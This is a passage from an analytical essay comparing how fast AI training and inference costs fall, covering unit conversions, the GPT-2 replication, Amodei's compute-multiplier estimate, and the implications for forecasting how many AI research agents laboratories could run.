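| Training rate | In dollars | GPQA Diamond gap (log points) | AIME gap (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.1× | 0.26 | 1.04 |
| 6× | 8.2× | −0.44 | 0.35 |
| 10× | 13.7× | −0.95 | −0.16 |

With a baseline of 6×, the GPQA Diamond gap disappears even before the conversion, since 5.3 is less than 6, and in dollars it clearly reverses. A gap remains for AIME, but dividing it into percentages no longer makes sense, because the markup estimate alone is 137% of the unconverted gap. With a baseline of 10×, training gets cheaper faster than inference on both comparisons.

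Hardware explains much less of the gap when the price trend is steeper. The gap between 3× for training and Epoch AI's median price trend of 50× is 2.81 log points, and hardware accounts for only 11% of it.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

Someone who trains a new model to match an old one can measure the fall in training cost directly in dollars. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. It took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, at $8 per chip-hour, for a total of about $43,000. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, describes how a small open-source project called nanochat beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 benchmarks after about three hours on eight H100s. At $24 an hour for all eight, that cost $73. Over seven years, the annual factor is

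(43,000 ÷ 73)^(1/7) ≈ 2.5.

Chip-hours fell about 220-fold, from 5,376 to 24, and the price of a chip-hour fell from $8 to $3. But an H100 does much more computation in an hour than a TPU v3, so part of the fall in chip-hours also came from better hardware. Dividing the annual factor by 1.37 leaves 1.8×, or 1.9× using Rahman's estimate of 1.30.

Karpathy credits hardware, software, algorithms and data without saying how much each contributed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests a split.

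| Source of the saving | Over seven years | Per year | Share in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× | 25% |
| Code tuned to the hardware | 2.5× | 1.14× | 14% |
| Better training text | 8× | 1.35× | 33% |
| All together | 600× | 2.5× | 100% |

Byrnes chose these numbers to show that the total was plausible and did not check them in detail. Only better algorithms and better text reduce the FLOP needed for a given score. Together they come to 40×, or 1.7× a year, which is close to Patel and Han's 1.9×.

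The GPT-2 comparison gives a rate of 2.5× a year, which is lower than any of the converted training estimates, the lowest of which is 4.1× a year in dollars. One likely reason is that GPT-2 is small. If some innovations help more in larger training runs, a model of its size misses most of their benefit. Karpathy also thinks 2.5× is an underestimate, because further savings are possible.

Other features of the comparison make progress look faster. Karpathy was trying to reach this score as cheaply as possible, while OpenAI was not. The three hours exclude evaluation. Nanochat was also trained on educational text, which suits benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, whereas GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit. The two models may not be equally good at other tasks.

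### Amodei's estimate of 4× a year

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also estimates the rate of training progress through budgets. He calls an improvement in training efficiency a "compute multiplier". With a 2× multiplier, for example, a company can reach 40% on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. He writes that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2×, and very occasionally large ones of about 10×. He guesses that progress comes to about 4× a year.

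It isn't clear whether Amodei's 4× includes hardware. He starts from a 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's rate for image classifiers. He then guesses 4×, because progress has probably sped up and the old figure left out efficiency and hardware. He also writes that new generations of chips have the same effect as better algorithms, so the 4× is most naturally read as a rate in dollars. Dividing by 1.37 to remove the hardware gain gives 2.9× in computation, close to Ho and colleagues' 3×. If the 4× excludes hardware, training gets about 5.5× cheaper a year in dollars.

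The difference affects Amodei's main example. DeepSeek said it had trained DeepSeek-V3 for about $6 million, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions. Amodei argued that a cost about 8 times lower would fit the trend, because costs fall about 4× a year and DeepSeek-V3 was roughly a factor of two behind the American models on the same curve. But if both companies trained on the same generation of chips, hardware progress contributed nothing to the cost gap, and the expected saving would be 2.9 × 2, or about 5.8×.

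Amodei also writes that shifts in the training curve shift the inference curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all benchmarks and had an API price about 10 times lower. The price therefore fell 6.3× a year, or 4.6× after removing hardware improvements. Both rates are faster than the 2.9× for training, but they come from comparing only two models, from different companies with different margins.

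### The charge of double counting

Byrnes argues that the 4× probably includes some improvements already included in other estimates. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' peak computation, then buy more chips and find that communication between them lowers utilisation to 40%. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5× compute multiplier, but an outsider who estimates training computation at 60% utilisation has already counted the benefit. Engineers may also need to change the training program to use a new chip's support for lower-precision arithmetic. If this saves a factor of 1.3, the company may attribute the saving to its engineers, even though a measure of peak FLOP per dollar already includes it as a hardware improvement.

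The savings are real in both cases. The error comes only from multiplying the 4× by another number that includes them. According to Epoch AI, spending on leading training runs grows 3.5× a year and the computation in them grows 5×. If the 4× is a rate in dollars, effective computation grows 3.5 × 4 = 14× a year. Starting from computation instead gives nearly the same result, 5 × 2.9, or about 14.6×. Multiplying 5 by 4 gives 20×, which counts hardware improvements twice.

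Utilisation is probably a small part of the problem. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected published utilisation figures for large training runs, which range from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024, with 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. Even the rise from 30% to 55% amounts to only 1.13× a year. Byrnes accepted the figures and revised the post to say that engineers work hard to keep utilisation from falling as chips get faster and clusters grow. This work lets companies train larger models but barely increases measured efficiency.

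Byrnes also finds the 4× implausible as a long-run rate. Over seven years it compounds to about 16,000×, which seems far too much for a period in which language models kept the same basic design. Commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate and had said progress sped up. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68× in 2020 to 4× in 2025, the five-year gain would be about 120×, compared with about 1,000× at a constant 4×. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up that much, since researchers in 2020 had more easy improvements left to find. One commenter thought growth in the number of researchers might have outweighed this.

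### Whether similar rates have similar causes

Three estimates of "algorithmic progress" look almost the same when expressed as halving times. Ho and colleagues' training rate gives about 8 months, Amodei's gives 6 months, and Gundlach and colleagues' inference rate of 3× a year gives about 7½ months. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, argues that the resemblance is a coincidence because each number has a different cause.

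Byrnes's discussion of Ho and colleagues' rate relies on the experiments showing that transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, so larger training runs alone can look like better algorithms. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, the research team's own summary, attributes 91% of the efficiency gains at 2025 scale to innovations whose advantage grows with scale.

Byrnes estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 come to less than 10×, or about 1.3× a year. The estimate allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts models, under 1.5× for five smaller changes that the experiments covered, and 2× for everything they left out.

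One commenter thought this was far too low. The experiments tested about six innovations, while the commenter counted more than 40, many of them in recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. A new training method called Muon might be worth 2× by itself. One of the experimenters replied that their paper and the one by Ho and colleagues both covered the years up to 2023, so most of these innovations were outside their scope. Byrnes raised the estimate from 3–5× to 10× after such comments.

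Another commenter questioned whether scale could distort Ho and colleagues' result in this way, because their data include many models from different years, trained with different amounts of computation. If all the models were transformers, and later ones were no better than earlier ones trained with the same computation, the fitted equation should show no progress. But the data go back to 2012 and include older designs, and the equation treats extra computation as equally helpful to old and new designs. If extra computation helps transformers more, some of their extra improvement will be counted as progress over time. The commenter also noted that computation increased over time in the data, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

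Ho, the first author of the original study, accepts much of the criticism. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho writes that almost all existing estimates were misleading, because they credited new algorithms with gains that came from better data or from scaling up a few older ideas. But Ho doubts that scale explains everything, because models improved a lot in the year before the essay without much growth in training computation. Better data can explain that improvement more easily. Ho's best guess of 10× a year is higher than the original study's 3×, so accepting Byrnes's explanation doesn't require accepting a low rate.

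Byrnes considers the inference rate roughly right but attributes it mainly to distillation. A commenter objected that distillation should help only once. Small models suddenly improve when developers first use it, but after that Gemini Flash, for example, should improve at the same pace as the larger Gemini Pro. Byrnes replied with an example in which one developer distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two small models might get the same scores, because the stronger original makes up for the smaller size. The second model would then need 2.5 times less computation per token, even if the distillation method hadn't changed.

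Both points seem right. Distillation passes improvements in the teacher model on to the student, and developers can improve the teacher just by spending more on training. Inference could therefore keep getting cheaper without any progress in training efficiency, as long as the largest models kept growing. If they stopped growing, this source of savings would soon run out.

The near match between 3× for training and 3.4× for open-weight inference is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause.

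### Differences that remain after conversion

Even in the same unit, the rates come from different years. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and Gundlach and colleagues' prices begin in April 2024, so the two datasets don't overlap. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, during the period the price data cover. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A study of training efficiency over the same months as the price data might well find a rate above 3×.

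The choice of benchmark can matter more than the difference between training and inference. Gundlach and colleagues used the same method and price records for GPQA Diamond and AIME, but got rates of 5.3× and 11.7×, which are 0.79 log points apart. The GPQA Diamond rate is only 0.57 log points above a training rate of 3×. Ho and colleagues used a different measure, loss on fixed texts. Amodei describes scaling curves as a crude average because models have different strengths. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much better than DeepSeek-V3 at real-world coding, so the two models' training costs can be compared only on particular tasks.

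Even on one benchmark, the comparison depends on the score. Inference prices fell 31× a year for the highest GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× for the lowest, or 23× and 1.2× at constant hardware prices. If training efficiency improved 3× a year, inference efficiency improved much faster than that for strong models and more slowly for weak ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of stronger models use distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more. A fair comparison would also need training rates for the same scores, rather than a single average such as 3× or 6×.

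Studies also differ in whether they track the best methods available or the models that catch up with a leader. MIRI's training estimates and Epoch AI's price trends both include catching up. In dollars, MIRI's median of 16× a year becomes 22×, which is slower than Epoch AI's median price trend of 50×, while MIRI's higher estimate of 60× becomes 82×, which is faster. The two MIRI estimates differ largely because they average the results differently, with the higher one weighting each score by the author's judgement. It is therefore unclear whether training or inference got cheaper faster, even when both studies include catching up.

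Differences between developers can also outweigh several years of progress. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, a commenter compared DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, with two families of models from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher needed about a tenth of the training computation to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. At 3× a year, an improvement that large would take about two years, yet Gopher was the older model. Byrnes suspects that Gopher's training text was better, since it included about 20 times as much text from books. Someone who studied only these models would conclude that training had become less efficient.

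Open-weight models raise a similar problem for the price studies, because they improve partly by catching up with closed ones. Earlier research that Gundlach and colleagues cite found the best open-weight models about a year behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag at four months since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. If the lag shrank by eight months during the 19 months of price data, open-weight models made 27 months' worth of progress in that time. Correcting for this would lower the GPQA Diamond rate from 4.6× a year to 2.9×, or from 3.4× to 2.1× at constant hardware prices. This correction may be too large, because the lag refers to the highest scores, and by November 2025 open-weight models were already the best value at low and medium costs.

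## What the choice of unit changes in forecasts of AI research

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over much of AI research, which could speed up AI development. They need to estimate how fast both training and inference efficiency improve. Training efficiency affects how capable a model a laboratory can build with a given amount of computation, and inference efficiency affects how many copies of that model can work on the laboratory's chips at once.

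### Counting copies

With the money taken out, the accounting identity gives the amount of work a laboratory's AI researchers can do:

tasks per hour = chips × peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation ÷ (tokens per task × FLOP per token)

The markup and the hourly cost of a chip no longer appear. If a provider halves its markup, customers can afford twice as many tasks, but the provider's own chips do no more work. More or faster chips do allow more copies, but forecasters usually project hardware separately, so using an efficiency rate that already includes cheaper hardware would count that saving twice.

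Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers and keeps the same chips for two years. Inference efficiency improves 3× a year, roughly the rate for open-weight models excluding hardware improvements. After two years, the laboratory can run the equivalent of 9,000 of the original researchers. Using Roodman and Bye's 13× annual fall in the price of a given benchmark score would instead give 169,000.

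| Annual factor | Growth in copies over two years | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 9,000 |
| 9.5× (13× without hardware gains of 1.37×) | 90× | 90,000 |
| 13× | 169× | 169,000 |

The last row is wrong for this laboratory because its hardware hasn't changed. But on a logarithmic scale, hardware explains only about a fifth of the difference between 9 and 169. Falling markups could explain the rest only if the ratio of price to serving cost fell tenfold in two years. A company that started at 6.7, SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic, would end up selling at a third below cost. So most of the remaining difference probably comes from differences in the models, benchmarks and scores the two studies cover.

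The right rate is still uncertain. AI systems that do research will probably need abilities that models have only just acquired, and Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls much faster when models have only recently reached it. A rate of 3× a year may therefore be too low. However, some of the early fall in price may come from the end of a launch premium, which doesn't let the laboratory run more copies of the model.

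A laboratory also can't use the same gain in parameter efficiency both to run more copies of a model and to make each copy more capable. Suppose that over two years training efficiency improves 9×, with 3× from parameter efficiency and 3× from data efficiency, and that better serving makes inference another 3× more efficient. The laboratory could train a model as good as the old one with a third of the parameters and run nine times as many copies. If it instead spent as much computation on training as before, the new model would have as many parameters as the old one. The laboratory could then run only three times as many copies, but each would be as capable as a model that once needed nine times the training computation. Multiplying nine times as many copies by the full improvement in capability would count the gain in parameter efficiency twice.

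### How published models treat the two rates

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses computation as its unit. It multiplies physical computation by a software factor to get "effective compute", both for training AI systems and for running them as workers. Because the same factor applies to both, a 9× gain in software gives nine times as many copies of a fixed quality. In the example above, the training gain alone would give only three times as many, because the other factor of three came from using data better. Whether Davidson's simplification overstates the number of copies depends on how much of the difference other savings, such as shorter answers and larger batches, make up.

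Daniel Eth and Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ask whether AI systems that improve their own software could keep accelerating without more chips. Their answer depends on how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If this number, r, is above 1, each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Their historical evidence measures the fall in the computation needed for a fixed level of performance, so it doesn't include price markups.

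Using price declines instead of efficiency gains could reverse the conclusion. If cumulative research effort doubled twice in a year while efficiency improved 3×, or 1.58 doublings, r would be 0.79 and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down. If the forecaster instead used a price decline of 13× a year, or 3.7 doublings, r would be 1.85 and progress would accelerate. These figures are illustrative, but a forecaster who put a price trend into this calculation could predict an explosion that the technical evidence did not support.

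Even a rate measured in FLOP may need adjusting for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. Some training gains appear only because training runs get larger, so a laboratory that can't increase its training computation should use the rate for runs of a fixed size (2.5× rather than 3.3× in Davidson's later example).

The *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, also starts from hardware. It converts chips into H100-equivalents, rating an H100 at about 15,800 units of "total processing performance", each equal to a trillion bit-operations per second. The forecast describes this measure as most directly relevant to training but a strong proxy for inference, and covers the computation for running research agents in a separate section.

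The separate treatment matters because agents need a lot of memory. A forecaster who counted only H100-equivalents would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity that Li measured, even though no price was involved.

Tadepalli's model bases its inference rate on prices. Before applying such a rate to a laboratory's own researchers, a forecaster would have to remove hardware gains and any change in markup. The model's training rates need no such correction, so leaving the inference rate uncorrected makes copies appear to multiply faster relative to improvements in capability.

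Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4× a year because of more and better chips. If a laboratory's capacity grew at this rate and inference efficiency improved 3×, it could run about 10 times as many copies each year. Multiplying 3.4× by 13× would give 44×, but would count the improvement in chips twice.

### How many agents the world's chips could run

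Two Epoch AI analyses published in October 2026 show the difference between counting agents and valuing their work. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could support, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind coding assistants.

Their calculation starts with high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips. They used projected shipments of this memory to work out how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in GB300 equivalents, and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run. The count does not use prices, so a different markup would not change it.

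Epoch AI summarises the result for leading models as about 30 to 170 million simultaneous agents. An agent running day and night works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job, so these agents would supply the working hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees. The range for Claude Fable 5 alone is 30 to 60 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run, the same chips could support 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

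The choice of model therefore changes the count by a factor of up to 63, more than two years of progress at 3× a year would. But an hour of DeepSeek V4 Pro's work may be worth less than an hour of Fable 5's. Hours are also a poor measure of output, since agents can work much faster than people and the quality of their work varies. If a new model needs half as many tokens per task, the number of sessions stays the same, but each one finishes twice as much work.

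The count also holds efficiency at today's level. If inference efficiency improved 3× a year from October 2026 to the end of 2027, the same chips could do about four times as much work, equivalent to 120 to 670 million of today's leading agents. At 13× a year, the range would be 740 million to 4.2 billion, but using that rate here would be a mistake. It would count better hardware twice, because converting the chips into GB300 equivalents already accounts for it.

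Li and Bye use prices only when they discuss revenue. If companies used 20% of the computation to serve paying customers at current API prices, they would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. A reader, Duane McMullen, objected that using current prices is a big assumption when prices fall by about half every quarter.

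The objection is weaker than it seems, because a chip's hourly revenue is the hourly cost of the chip multiplied by the markup. When a price falls because each task needs less computation, the chip completes more tasks per hour, and its revenue stays the same as long as customers buy the extra work. Revenue per chip falls if the markup shrinks or chips get cheaper to rent. If a markup of 6.7× disappeared, revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion would fall to $0.4 to $0.8 trillion. Li and Bye regard demand as the main uncertainty, and fast efficiency gains make demand more important, since customers would have to find uses for far more work.

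### Agent use inside OpenAI

The other analysis covers researchers who already work with agents. Edelman and Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued the tokens used by OpenAI's researchers at API prices. They fitted trends that could change slope at certain dates, and found that the value had recently been doubling about once a month. At that pace, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long.

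OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI doesn't pay these prices for its own tokens. If its margin were 85%, which is SemiAnalysis's estimate for Anthropic, $600 of tokens would cost about $90 to produce. A constant markup would not affect the doubling time, but a change in the mix of models would. The software developer Willison (2026) guessed that a jump in late July came from researchers getting access to a new model. If they switched to a model with twice the price per token but used the same number of agents and tokens, the dollar value of their use would double.

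Measuring in dollars can also understate growth. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls 13× a year, it falls by a factor of about 1.24 a month. If that rate applied to OpenAI's work, a monthly doubling in dollars would mean about 2.5 times as much work of a given quality each month.

Agent hours are closer to what someone needs to forecast how many AI copies will be running. OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is almost 25 agent hours per human workday, or about one agent running continuously for each person at work. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

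These agents are not yet independent researchers. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. The extra hours therefore do not add to human research effort one for one. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks, along with the computation needed for experiments. Chips used to run AI researchers are unavailable for those experiments.

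### When dollars are the right unit

A company that buys AI through an API pays the whole price, including the markup and the cost of hardware, so the price trend is the right one for forecasting when AI will be as cheap as a human worker. Suppose a task costs $1,000 with an AI model and $100 with a human worker. If the price falls 13× a year, AI will be as cheap as the worker in about 11 months. At 3× a year, it would take 25 months. The cost of checking the AI's work would delay either date.

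Outside companies also budget for AI use in dollars. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, or about $75,000 over 250 working days. $300 buys around 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Usage at $600 a day would cost an outside company $150,000 a year, which it could compare directly with a salary. In November, OpenAI also compared its researchers' use of agents with the cost of human labour.

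If a shortage of chips raised prices, outside companies could afford fewer agents, but a laboratory could still run just as many on its own chips. Epoch AI found signs that demand for tokens was growing about 10× a year, much faster than capacity, and warned that access to the best models could become more expensive.

However, the laboratory would give up more revenue by doing so. If it could sell all its capacity to customers, it would lose a sale at the API price for each token its researchers used. A laboratory may therefore have good reason to value internal use in dollars when dividing its chips between customers and its own research. Chips can also move between research projects. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the Astra portion of the reinforcement-learning workloads it analysed lost 59.2% of its chips within a week, and other models took up about 85% of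 those chips.
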